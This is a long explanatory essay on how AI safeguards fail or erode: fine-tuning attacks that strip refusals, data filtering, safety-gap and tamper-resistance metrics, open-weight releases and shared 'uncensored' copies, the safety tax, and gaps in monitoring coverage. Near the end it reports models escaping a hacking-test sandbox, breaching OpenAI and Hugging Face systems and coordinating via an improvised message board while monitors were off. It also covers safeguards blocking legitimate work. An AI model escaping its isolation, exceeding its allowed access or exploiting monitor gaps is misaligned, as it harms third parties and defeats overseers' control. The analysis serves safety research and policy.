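For years, defences were hard to compare because papers used different attacks and scores. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless reply) to 1 (full, specific help). For the main set of models, they tried 40 variations of each attack and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but could no longer do much.

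For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in a smaller set of trials, so size gave no protection. The developer's ordinary safety training didn't protect models reliably either. Post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models ended up somewhat less harmful after attack than the versions without post-training, but post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 models ended up more harmful, seemingly because they gave more useful answers to harmful requests.

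Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama 3 model with a published defence already built in. Two of the defences helped a little:

| Defence | Worst harmfulness score after attack | General knowledge score before attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR did best against deliberate attack, but it cut the model's general knowledge score by more than half. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal signals for harmful and harmless requests apart, made almost no difference to a determined attacker. It did help against accidental damage to safeguards. After fine-tuning on harmless material, the CRL model averaged 0.26 for harmfulness, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

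Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' general knowledge scores to below 0.10, but the models were still harmful after the attacks.

These experiments all concern fine-tuning and similar changes, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that safeguards designed to resist such training were also brittle against tampering that takes fewer resources and needs no training.

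### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. To test this idea, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, alike except that some never saw documents on biology that could help with weapons. They used a list of telltale terms to flag suspect documents, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which of these to drop during the last stage of training. The stricter filter removed about 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

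The filtered models did no better than guessing on one form of the biosecurity test, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific text, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had undone the other defences, did not restore the filtered knowledge.

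This is the best result in the field, and the safety tax is unusually low, so a developer could adopt filtering without falling behind. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier laboratories already do some basic filtering. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers that had mentioned filtering by 2025 had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

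Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a 10,000-step run takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly $50. The original paper acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 steps can run 10,000, but suggests that good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and they are deliberately harmless. The paper suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If this is right, *r* for a filtered model is mostly the cost of expertise, and filtering would stop a lone amateur but perhaps not a well-funded group. Nobody has tested how much material an attacker would need.

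Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance by attaching a scientific paper or letting it search the web. O'Brien and his co-authors gave their filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Adding a second defence, called *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, stopped them from using the passage. But no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. However, somebody who has already found the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little.

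Filtering also fails to prevent bad behavior that needs no special knowledge. Models trained on data without toxic text are not consistently harder to turn toxic, and some are easier to trick. O'Brien and his co-authors suggest that this is because a precise fact appears in only a few documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Filtering therefore cannot replace refusals, which have to cover fraud and harassment as well as weapons.

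The record of filtering is mixed even for knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and say that results may depend on the details of the filter. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported that leaving viral proteins out of the training data for models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

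The results for larger models in that study are encouraging. The largest model had 20 times as many parameters as a mid-sized one, but restoring its performance took about 50 times as much computing. Filtering also removed more ability from larger models to begin with. If both trends continued, undoing a filter on a very large model would cost much more than $80. However, the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters, a fraction of the size of a leading chatbot.

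*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that steers dangerous knowledge into one part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. One training run therefore produces two models, and the developer could keep the complete one for trusted biologists. According to the paper, the method would probably share filtering's weakness when a user supplies the information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists durable removal of dangerous knowledge among the problems researchers need to solve.

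### The safety gap

Removing a safeguard matters only if the model has dangerous capabilities that the safeguard was restraining. Dombrowski and colleagues measure this with the *safety gap*, the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate usable capability by multiplying the model's score on WMDP, a proxy for what it knows, by its compliance rate, the share of plainly dangerous requests that it answers instead of refusing.

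Suppose a model gets 70% of the knowledge questions right. With its safeguards it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and after fine-tuning it complies with 95%. If its knowledge stays the same, the gap is

0.70 × 0.95 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63

Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of five sizes. The models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology before the removal and up to 95% after it. Their scores on knowledge tests hardly changed, which is good evidence that refusal training had left their knowledge intact.

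The gap grew with the size of the model. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. But with the safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer that tested only the finished product would therefore see no increase in danger from one generation to the next, even as the danger from a tampered copy kept rising. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

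A model that refuses nothing has a safety gap of zero because it has no safeguards to remove, so a small gap does not show that a model is safe. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied unusually often even with its safeguards on, which made its gap smaller without making it safer. The knowledge score also starts well above zero. Random guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions scores 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. With the compliance rates above, a model that used only that method would have a gap of 0.41. How the gap grows with model size is therefore more informative than its absolute level.

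Fine-tuning also made the Llama models worse at answering harmless trivia, by 10 to 30 percentage points, a drop that did not show up in the multiple-choice score. The drop was smaller in the larger models, which are the most worth attacking.

### The tamper resistance integral

The safety gap compares a model before and after an attack but doesn't measure how long the attack took. A safeguard that holds for 400 fine-tuning steps before collapsing gives more protection than one that collapses after 50, even if both models end up the same. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) proposes a score that includes the time between the start of the attack and the collapse.

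They stop the attack every 100 steps and take two measurements. *Safety* is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and *capability* is its average score on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point *t* and add up the results over an attack of length *T*:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*

The *tamper resistance integral* is the area under the curve of safety times capability. Because it multiplies the two, a model must be both safe and capable to score high.

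For an example, set the length of a 500-step attack to 1, and take two models whose capability stays at 0.6 throughout. Each starts with a safety of 0.75, the level of guessing, and falls to 0.30 once the safeguard fails. The first model's safeguard fails at step 400, and the second's at step 50:

| | Before failure | After failure | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 400 | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.036 | 0.396 |
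| Fails at step 50 | 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.045 | 0.9 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.162 | 0.207 |

A test at the start and end alone would rate them equal.

Dahlgren and Muhamed scored 11 models. TAR came last, with 0.145 in their ranking (0.161 in their text), because it was very safe but had lost most of its general ability. A Llama 3 model with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while an undefended Llama of the same size, from a slightly later release, scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, so that difference is too small to mean anything.

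Two small models with no special defence scored highest: Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and a Qwen3 model (0.334). The authors suggest that Phi-3's carefully selected training data may explain its result, which would fit the findings on filtering. But a model that knows little biology counts as safe even without a safeguard, so a high score does not show that a safeguard held. The score also does not cover what happens if an attacker continues fine-tuning past step 500.

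### Attackers, customers and competitors

Competition between AI companies causes very little of this fine-tuning. A person who wants help with a weapon would remove the refusals from a downloaded model even if one company made every model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A law requiring every developer to build in the same refusals would not take away the motive to remove them.

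Market pressure acts earlier, when developers choose which safeguards to install and which services to sell. It makes them unlikely to adopt a defence like TAR, which removes much of the model's general ability, and more likely to adopt filtering, which removes little. It also gives them a reason to offer fine-tuning as a service. Organizations routinely adapt models to their own documents and tasks, and a company that didn't allow this would lose their business to one that did.

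In *hosted fine-tuning*, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The customer can use that copy but never receives the weights. The developer can therefore protect the safeguards in ways that it can't after releasing the weights, since it can't recall a downloaded copy. It can screen the uploaded examples and reject harmful ones, change the training itself (for instance, by mixing in examples of refusals), or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that only a provider that controls the process can count on the last two. The developer also keeps the controls it has over any closed-weight model, such as filters and monitoring, and can check who its customers are.

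Screening training data is the weakest of these protections. The 2023 attack on GPT-4 was an early warning, and researchers have since shown that an attacker can disguise harmful training data so that each example looks innocent. Casper and colleagues describe reliable detection of such data as an unsolved problem. A provider that relied on screening alone would end up with a private copy that had lost its refusals, while its records showed only harmless training data. The main remaining protection would be the filters on the finished model, which cost money to run on every request.

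Stricter screening also turns away legitimate customers. A security firm's training data may be full of attack code, and a hospital's may be full of descriptions of poisons and overdoses. Each such customer lost adds to *c*, and a rival with a looser screen can pick them up. Competition can therefore wear down a safeguard even when there is no attacker.

Developers' and users' interests align better when fine-tuning damages safeguards by accident. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents doesn't want it to start explaining how to launder money, so the bank benefits if the chatbot's refusals survive. Defences that fail against determined attackers can still work in such cases. When Hossain and colleagues shortened their attack and made only a small share of the training examples harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of one Qwen3 model from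 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, the defence was largely ineffective on every model they tried.

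## Releasing model weights openly

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control it keeps in hosted fine-tuning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The weights have been public since August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone who runs their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring and cheaply remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

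### What the developer can no longer do

A developer can publish its filters together with the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable the filters. Monitoring and bans depend on accounts, which people running the model on their own computers don't have. If the developer fixes a fault in a later version, users don't have to install it.

Developers also can't withdraw a model once they have released its weights, as they can with a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the previous version because outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Governments can also order a closed model withdrawn. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Such an order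 could stop companies from hosting an open model, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Users download gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly in August 2025, more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Filtering the training data leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, and those gaps are still there when someone downloads the weights. Filtering is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, which has other protections.

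Some leading open models had few working safeguards to lose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks but complied when testers repeated the request a few times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

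The extra two weeks of work on GLM-5.3 don't seem to have made its safeguards strong. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its weights closed, so they have an interest in this result, but it is consistent with what the two government institutes found in other open models.

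### Who releases weights, and why

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their best models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published weights only for weaker models, and Anthropic had published none. None of the released models had tamper-resistant safeguards.

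More companies have since released the weights of strong models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo, now the leading American open model, on December 1. In April, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service, but an open version was available by October. Lambert's (2026) Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, lists that version among current open models.

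Keeping weights closed is a safeguard whose cost to the developer depends on its market position. A company with the best model can charge a high price for access and would lose much of that income if anyone could run a copy, so closed weights protect its revenue as well as the public. A company without the best model has less income to protect and more to gain from being widely used. The weights of the leading models will therefore probably stay closed for as long as leading is profitable, while companies that fall behind will have a growing reason to publish theirs.

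Releasing weights can help a challenger attract customers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Moonshot promised to release the weights 11 days after the launch. Open models are attractive to build products on because customers who run them themselves keep their data private, and the developer can't change or discontinue the model they rely on. According to Lambert, big companies also release weights to make whatever is sold alongside their own products cheap. For example, a cloud company that rents out computers benefits when good models are free.

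Countries also compete over open models. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, called the issue "a U.S. versus China question" in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). He argued that American AI executives would hardly lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious threat. By September the US government had considered banning open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

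Company rules do little to restrain these releases. As of mid-2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai's two-week delay was a kind of policy constraint. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying a release.

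### How long closed models can withhold a capability

Suppose every closed model reliably refuses to write a certain kind of computer attack. Once an open model can write it, anyone who can run that model can get the attack despite those refusals. Safeguards on closed models alone can therefore withhold a capability for no longer than open models lag behind closed ones, and for less time if somebody gets past the safeguards first.

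Estimates of open models' lag behind closed ones depend on what researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had a given score and the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The research group Epoch AI averages the lag of the best open models on its own index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a separate Epoch index for hacking. The government institutes run their own tests.

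| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, tests from April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
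| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag probably understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. CAISI found a similar discrepancy in GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written.

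It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so that lag has shortened. But Epoch's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how long a company can withhold a specific capability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly strong at building attacks.

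Test scores give that comparison some support. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The scores come from different testers, but the two testers got similar results for the older GLM-5.2 (24.4 from Z.ai and 21.4 from CAISI). Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3, at its release, level with closed models from around February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up on this kind of task but not on hacking in general.

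Either way, the restriction gave defenders a few months, and some of the flaws were still open when it ended. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

A capability doesn't reach everybody on the day of release. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick, which is more than an ordinary home computer has. But attackers can rent larger machines. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year.

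Open models also become reliable gradually. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an attack on a small simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

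### Stripped copies and licences

People who remove a model's refusals often share the result. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (meaning that someone has removed the model's refusals), according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This count is a rough guide to the supply, because several entries may be versions of the same model, many may be too weak to be dangerous, and some stripped models may not have such a tag.

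A count of this kind also can't show how soon after a release the first stripped copy appears. The delay may be short, since removal is so cheap. Once someone uploads a stripped copy, nobody else has to do the work, so *r*, the cost of removal, falls to the cost of a download.

Hugging Face has a content policy and removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still on the site in November. Deleting a model from the site makes it harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies.

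A licence is a rule that comes with the weights, but many developers attach very few conditions. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss have standard licences that let anyone use, change and sell the models, according to Lambert. Other licences mostly protect the developer's business. Moonshot requires large companies that host Kimi K3 for others to sign a separate agreement, and it requires products above a certain size to display the model's name. Neither requirement applies to internal use, according to TechInformed, so a criminal who ran Kimi K3 privately would not be breaking these terms. Z.ai requires a security review for GLM-5.3, but only from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, which are unlikely to be the main threat.

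A few licences, including those for Meta's Llama models, prohibit harmful uses. Google also prohibited such uses for the first three generations of its Gemma models and reserved the right to restrict the models' use remotely, but it then released Gemma 4 under a standard permissive licence. Z.ai did the opposite, releasing GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and then placing conditions on GLM-5.3. In both cases, copies of the older models kept their old terms.

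Lambert says that many of these custom terms have not been tested in court, and that the requirements to display a model's name have largely "never stuck". No developer is known to have used a licence to stop someone from running a model stripped of its safeguards. A developer could sue a hosting company with a known address and revenue to lose, but it would first have to find a private user, who might have done the harm by then.

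### Copying a closed model's abilities

A rival can obtain much of a closed model's ability without its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model learns how to solve the problems, but it learns to refuse requests only if the developer keeps refusals in the training data. It also lacks the original's filters and monitoring, which run on the owner's servers.

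American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using outputs to build competing models, so their protection against distillation is also partly a rule, and they have to catch customers who break it.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much distillation has shortened the lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", probably six months behind, and better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because a rival can't collect examples of attacks from a closed model that refuses to write them. Such refusals would therefore slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities more than the spread of others.

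It's unclear from the lag figures whether this happens. Epoch's estimates are consistent with it, at about four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind in general ability and only four in hacking.

### The case for openness

Openness has safety benefits of its own, because outside researchers can examine and modify an open model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, and some of AISI's own work depends on access to weights. Many supporters of open release also worry about a few companies controlling a powerful technology. Mozilla gives more everyday examples of the benefits, such as a Māori broadcaster building speech models for a language with almost no commercial market and East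 African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones without a signal.

Defenders against hackers also use open models. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but this did not work, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack data, which a filter can easily mistake for an attack. The company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

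The most important argument for release is that only the *marginal risk* counts, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. If a model is no better at virology than one that is already public, withholding it protects nobody. This argument is sound for a single release, but the small risks it permits can compound over many. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 5% more likely than the best open model before it. Every developer could call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the risk would be 63% higher.

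OpenAI tried to measure the added risk before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and train it further, so they did this themselves (Wallace et al., 2025). They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks related to creating biological threats and access to a web browser, and in hacking, using problems from security competitions. The resulting model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially more. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model.

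This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures the model that an attacker would have. Its main weakness is that the result reflects the fine-tuning methods and training material available at the time, and the weights will still be available when those improve. The test also did not make the weights any harder to attack. Any protection it gave came from OpenAI's willingness to hold back a model that failed, which is a policy constraint that binds only OpenAI. On July 23, 2026, the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot then published the weights.

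## Cutting safeguards that cost money, speed or capability

A company that keeps its weights closed avoids most of the tampering that open models face. But it can weaken its own safeguards at any time, and its customers may never notice. Its motive is the safety tax, meaning the compute, capability, customers and time that developers lose by using safeguards.

### Compute

A *reasoning model* writes out its thinking before it answers or acts, and researchers call this text its *chain of thought*. In August 2026 OpenAI made automated monitoring of this text, and of the actions that follow it, mandatory across much of its internal work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (*Inference* means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights.)

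The system uses small classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorized access, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It sends the most serious alerts straight to staff and expects them to pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

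The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, and the company has not said what share of its total compute that is, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute and monitors only inference that costs $3 billion. Monitoring then costs $600 million, or 6% of the compute budget. Monitoring everything would cost $2 billion, as in the earlier example.

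A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. That protects sales, but OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors are paying. Leike's worry that customers will switch providers applies less to internal monitoring, which doesn't make the product slower or more expensive for them.

### Capability

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured this in reasoning models, whose training to reason had made them better at hard problems but more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned these models on examples of safe behavior, then tested them again for harmful answers and on three reasoning benchmarks.

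Researchers compared two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal teaches a model to refuse outright, and SafeChain contains safe answers with the reasoning behind them. Training on either set made the models safer but worse at reasoning. With DirectRefusal, reasoning accuracy fell by 15.16 percentage points in a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points in a model called LIMO. The researchers thought SafeChain might do less damage to the DeepSeek model's reasoning because a related DeepSeek model had written its examples. But SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less in that model than in others.

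A loss of 15 points would seriously harm a commercial product. A model that solved 70% of a customer's problems before safety training would solve 55% afterwards. However, the result applies to safety training added as a separate step after reasoning training, and developers can combine the two in other ways.

Later papers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds the loss into its definition of the safety tax, saying that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves the question open. If *J*₀ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and *J* its score afterwards, then

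safety tax = *J*₀ − *J* if *J* < *J*₀, and zero otherwise

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the tax. The 2025 survey describes one study of RLHF in which *model merging*, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best but still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other approaches, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, or using safety examples with shorter chains of thought. SAVeR² teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for answers that a program can check. It aims to improve safety without reducing general ability.

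These are research methods, and developers seldom publish their own models' scores from before and after safety training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much capability the leading models lose from this training, or whether a new model is better at reasoning partly because its developer did less of it.

### Lost customers

A safeguard that blocks legitimate work gives customers a reason to go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 attack on its systems. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

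The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than earlier safeguards, but OpenAI conceded that they "can create friction for benign users". It let those users retry a blocked request on a weaker model and promised to keep reducing the inconvenience. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks on its next model, Astra, can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

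Developers don't publish how many customers they lose this way, so this is the hardest part of the tax to measure. The remedy is also hard to judge from outside. If OpenAI reports fewer wrongful refusals next year, it may have made its classifiers more accurate or more lenient, and a user whose request now goes through couldn't tell which.

### Time

Testing delays a release, and a developer loses more from the delay when competitors are close. If a new model would lead the market for four months before a rival's next release overtook it, an extra month of testing would use up a quarter of that lead.

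In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test new models for dangers, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is plausible for tests that a program can run and score, so the amount of testing need not have fallen as much as the time allowed for it. But automation helps less with problems that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

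Reports on the tests also came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, the developer may still have run the tests, but outsiders can't object to the results before the public starts using the model.

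In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its Astra model for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, and it promised a full report at launch. But Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, only six days at its offices to investigate the July break-out, and no access to the internal model largely responsible.

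### How a safeguard shrinks without an announcement

A developer can save much of a safeguard's cost without switching it off, so it has no removal to announce. It can monitor fewer activities, raise the level of suspicion needed to trigger an alarm, use a smaller and cheaper model as the monitor, or exempt internal work.

Small cuts of this kind multiply. The share of dangerous actions that a monitor stops is roughly

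coverage × detection rate × share of alarms that staff act on

Suppose a company monitors everything its AI agents do, detects 90% of dangerous actions, and acts on 90% of the resulting alarms. It stops 81% of dangerous actions. If it instead monitors 60% of what the agents do, detects 75% of the dangerous actions in that share, and acts on 70% of the alarms, it stops only 32%. The company could still truthfully say that it monitors its agents and responds to alarms.

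### The monitoring that wasn't running

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much a gap in coverage can matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during a test of their hacking ability, several models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

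OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had monitored only what it called the "highest risk workloads". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

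The tests also ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers, including safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer of risky actions. Leaving out some of these makes sense, because a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. But a monitor that only reads what the model is doing and alerts staff doesn't make the model refuse, so OpenAI could have measured the models' full hacking ability with its monitors on.

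OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI's own network therefore had less protection from its models than its customers did. This kind of exemption is easy to overlook because outsiders can test a public product but not a company's internal research systems.

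Staff also missed chances to respond. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later.

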